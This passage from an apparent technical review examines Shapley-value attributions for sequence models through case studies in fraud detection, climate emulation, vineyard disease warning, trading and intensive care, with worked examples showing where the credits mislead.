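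The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, with a mean credit of 0.28. The event before it, often a login, received 0.06. Bento and colleagues explained the first flagged prediction in each sequence, which probably raised the 41% figure. At that point, the latest event has just pushed the score over the threshold, so its credit is likely to be high.

The credit given to the latest transaction varied widely between accounts. In one account with a score of 0.57, the latest transaction received a credit of 0.36, and the single cell for its unusually large amount received 0.21. In another account with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction received only 0.001. The largest credit, 0.48, went to an enrollment four events earlier, with a login and two transactions in between.

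Fraud experts recognised the sequence of enrollment, login and transaction as a typical takeover. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't test whether the credits are accurate.

The client's age had an average credit of 0.090, behind only the type of transaction (0.29) and the type of event (0.092). This led Bento and colleagues to audit the model for bias, and they found a higher false-positive rate for older clients, although they give no figures.

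The credit alone could not have established this, because a model can use age and still make the same number of errors in every age group, or ignore age and make more errors in some groups because of inputs related to age. The audit also does not prove that the age column caused the difference. Retraining the network without that column would test this.

TimeSHAP also gave zero credit to two variables in every sequence. Each had the same value throughout the raw data, so replacing it with its average changed nothing. The explanation was right, but a simple check of the columns would have revealed the same problem.

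### Lagged outputs in a climate-economy emulator

Some forecasting models use their own earlier outputs as lagged inputs, and these inputs often receive the most credit. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, for example, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models to imitate integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and climate to project emissions up to 2100. Their XGBoost model predicts each output from current inputs, such as population and the carbon price, and from that output's two previous values. The other two, an LSTM and a Transformer, receive no earlier outputs.

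In the XGBoost model of carbon dioxide emissions, the input with the highest attribution was the lagged output. Shin and colleagues warn that such an attribution reflects the model's recursive design and does not identify an outside driver of emissions.

Suppose emissions at each step are 90% of the previous step's, minus 2 if there is a carbon tax. After five steps with the tax, emissions are about 8.2 lower than without it. If the background data come from the no-tax path, the current tax has a Shapley value of −2 and lagged emissions have a value of −6.2. Three quarters of the tax's effect is therefore attributed to lagged emissions, because the earlier taxes lowered them.

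The other two models explained 97.1% and 98.5% of the variation in the test data, against 97.5% for XGBoost, so accurate predictions do not require lagged outputs. The carbon price received the most credit for carbon dioxide in both models, and it also ranked first among the outside inputs in XGBoost.

This agreement across the three models is stronger evidence than a single ranking, particularly because Shin and colleagues used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and a gradient-based method for the other two models. But the highest-ranked outside input differed between models for gas, nuclear energy, methane and nitrous oxide. Shin and colleagues call the patterns suggestive. Rerunning one of the original simulations with a different carbon price would test them directly.

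Two details of the data also affect how to read the credits. First, the LSTM and the Transformer have extra columns that record whether each input is missing, and some of these rank highly. Different simulations leave out different inputs, so these columns help indicate which simulation the models are imitating. A high credit for "solar cost missing" would not mean that solar costs matter. Second, about half of the series switch from five-year to ten-year steps later in the century, but the models treat all steps alike. The same lag column can hold emissions from five years ago in one row and from ten years ago in another.

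### Lag intervals of different lengths

A long stretch of history can receive more credit than a short one only because it contains more columns. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. Its XGBoost model predicts whether a new period of mildew risk will begin in a vineyard within three to seven days. The model uses 26 weather and calendar variables for each of 30 days, or 780 columns.

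They applied TreeSHAP to the test year, averaged the absolute credits for each column and summed these averages within each of four intervals. They then divided each interval's share of the credit by its share of the 30 days, which is also its share of the columns. A ratio of 1 means the interval has average credit per column.

| Days before the prediction | Number of days | Share of credit | Share of columns | Size-adjusted share |
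|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3 | 9.3% | 10.0% | 0.93 |
| 3–6 | 4 | 7.1% | 13.3% | 0.53 |
| 7–13 | 7 | 14.3% | 23.3% | 0.61 |
| 14–29 | 16 | 69.3% | 53.3% | 1.30 |

The oldest interval has 7.5 times as much credit as the newest, but only 1.4 times as much per column. If every column had the same credit, the oldest interval would still get 53.3% of the total. Summing absolute credits favors longer intervals even more, because they contain more small random credits, which add up instead of cancelling.

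Correcting for the number of variables in each group can also change which type of variable ranks first. Humidity received 34.3% of the credit and the calendar variables 21.1%. But there are eight humidity variables and four calendar variables, so the calendar variables have a higher size-adjusted share, at 1.37 compared with 1.11 for humidity.

A size-adjusted share is an average over the days in an interval, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose one day in the oldest interval received half of all the credit and the other 29 days in the input shared the rest equally. The interval's adjusted share would be 1.42, but that day's would be 15. An analyst should therefore look at individual days before concluding that a whole interval matters.

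XGBoost did better when Dimitrovski and colleagues trained it on 14 days of history instead of 30. It detected 7 of the 8 risk periods in the test year, compared with 6 for the 30-day model, and the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 0.350 to 0.565. Yet the columns left out of the 14-day model had received 69% of the credit, and the oldest days appear to be the most important even after the correction.

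TreeSHAP can be correct here because it describes how the fitted model uses its columns, including any that make its forecasts worse. The calendar columns may explain part of the credit for old days. The date 20 days ago reveals the season just as well as today's date does, so the trees can use either column. Credit for the older date then reflects the season, not an event 20 days ago.

The weather variables together received 79% of the credit, but XGBoost detected slightly more risk periods on average with the calendar alone (6.8 of 8) than with the calendar and weather combined (6.0). A simple rule based on how often risk periods had begun in each month also detected six. The risk labels come from records of fungicide treatment, so the model may partly have learned when the grower usually sprays.

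These differences are uncertain because they come from only eight risk periods in one test year. But they are enough to rule out treating the credits as evidence that weather two to four weeks earlier causes mildew.

### From credits to a simpler trading model

In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) tested whether credits could help them build a better model. They trained a neural network on trades in ten US stocks during June 2024. It predicts the next price change and the next signed volume (positive for purchases, negative for sales) from the previous 20 trades.

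They also fitted a linear model with the same lags. By the formula given earlier, a plot of a lag's marginal credit in this model against the lag's value must be a straight line. Each line serves as a reference for that lag, so a curve in the network's credits points to a nonlinear effect. An analyst could also run the attribution software on the linear model and compare its output with the formula, one lag at a time.

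The network gave most of the credit to the latest trade. Its credit for volume levelled off for large trades. Its credit for the latest price change depended on whether the trade had been a purchase or a sale. Naviglio and Lillo turned these patterns into an equation that uses only the latest price change $r_{t-1}$ and signed volume $v_{t-1}$:

$$\hat r_t = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \operatorname{sign}(v_{t-1})\bigl[C - D\tanh(\lambda |r_{t-1}|)\bigr].$$

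The first $\tanh$ term means that a purchase pushes the price up, but making a large purchase larger adds little. The term in brackets is positive if the latest trade left the price unchanged, so the push continues. If the price has already moved far enough, it becomes negative, which predicts a partial reversal. A second equation of the same form predicts signed volume.

Naviglio and Lillo estimated the equations on the first half of the data and tested them on the second half. The table shows their results averaged over the ten stocks.

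| Model | Trades used | Variation explained, price changes | Variation explained, signed volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 20 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Neural network | 20 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Equations based on the credits | 1 | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| The same equations with older trades added | 20 | 8.5% | 9.9% |

For price changes, the equation beat the linear model on all ten stocks and the neural network on seven. Adding older trades hardly helped, which supports attributing the network's forecasts mostly to the latest trade. For signed volume, older trades noticeably improved the forecasts for five stocks, so the latest trade alone is not enough to forecast it.

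In the strongest check in these case studies, the conclusions led to better forecasts on data that the equations had not been fitted to. But this doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary, because simple averages of the data show many of the same patterns. Naviglio and Lillo used those averages to check the network.

The equation also does not translate the credits exactly. Naviglio and Lillo treat the whole bracketed term as the contribution of the price change, but the term also depends on volume, so Shapley's rule would divide it between the two inputs. Suppose purchases and sales are equally common, and the bracket is equally likely to be 2 or −2 in either case. After a purchase with a bracket of 2, the term adds 2 to the forecast, and each input receives 1 under Shapley's rule. This mismatch does not make the forecasts worse, because Naviglio and Lillo estimated the equation's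 parameters from the data, not from the credits.

### A new explanation every day in intensive care

TimeSHAP was designed to explain one prediction per sequence, but a hospital may want an updated prediction every day. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues adapted it to explain daily predictions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024). Their recurrent network estimates each day whether a patient has an infection that resists several antibiotics. They used data from 3,502 intensive-care patients at a hospital near Madrid, 548 of whom had such an infection.

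To explain the prediction for day $t$, their method, IT-SHAP, switches days on and off only up to that day. The network receives

$$(X_{1:t} \odot M_{1:t})\,D_z + B_{1:t}(I - D_z),$$

where $X$ holds the patient's values, $B$ the background averages and $D_z$ the on-off pattern, as in TimeSHAP. The mask $M$ is 1 where a value exists and 0 where it is missing, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. Under this formula, a missing value counts as 0 when its day is present and as the average when its day is absent. A day can therefore receive credit partly because of a value that nobody recorded.

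A 14-day stay produces 14 predictions and 105 daily credits, because day 1 appears in all 14 explanations and day 14 in only one. A day's credit can change from one explanation to the next, and so can the baseline. For example, the network might give a higher probability after ten average days than after five, because long stays increase the risk of infection. That rise would be part of the baseline, so no day would get credit for it. A doctor who compares explanations from different days therefore also needs to see their baselines.

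Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues identify earlier cultures of non-resistant bacteria, certain antibiotics and conditions in the unit as important factors. These are medically plausible, but a high attribution for an antibiotic doesn't show that it increased the risk. Doctors may have prescribed it because they already suspected a resistant infection. The label also stays positive for up to 14 days after the first resistant culture, so later predictions can use treatments that began after the diagnosis. Explaining only predictions made before that culture would exclude those treatments, but earlier prescriptions could still reflect doctors' suspicions.

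### How people divide credit between two symptoms

To find out how people naturally divide credit, Lundberg and colleagues showed the small disease-risk tree described earlier to 34 participants, recruited online without regard to machine-learning expertise. Having both fever and cough adds 60 points to the average risk, and the participants divided these points between the two symptoms.

The most common answer was to split the credit equally between fever and cough, as TreeSHAP does. A smaller group gave more credit to fever, which the tree tests first, and an even smaller group gave more to cough, as the older Saabas method does.

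The study supports giving equal credit to two inputs with the same role, but it can't distinguish Shapley values from other rules that do this. The two symptoms are also independent, so the study doesn't show how people would divide credit between correlated inputs.

The participants also weren't told when the symptoms began. If the fever had started two days before the cough, ordinary Shapley values would still give 30 points to each symptom. Adding the earlier symptom first would give 20 to fever and 40 to cough, because fever alone raises the expected risk from 20 to 40. But psychological work cited by Heskes and colleagues suggests that people tend to blame the first event in a chain, which would give fever the larger share. Repeating the study with dated symptoms would show whether people's sense of a fair split changes, and in which direction.

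A way of splitting credit that people find natural may not help them make decisions. Bento and colleagues intended their explanations mainly for fraud analysts, but they report only that the credits matched what experts already knew about fraud. Testing whether the explanations help analysts would require them to judge similar cases with and without the explanations, including cases the network gets wrong.
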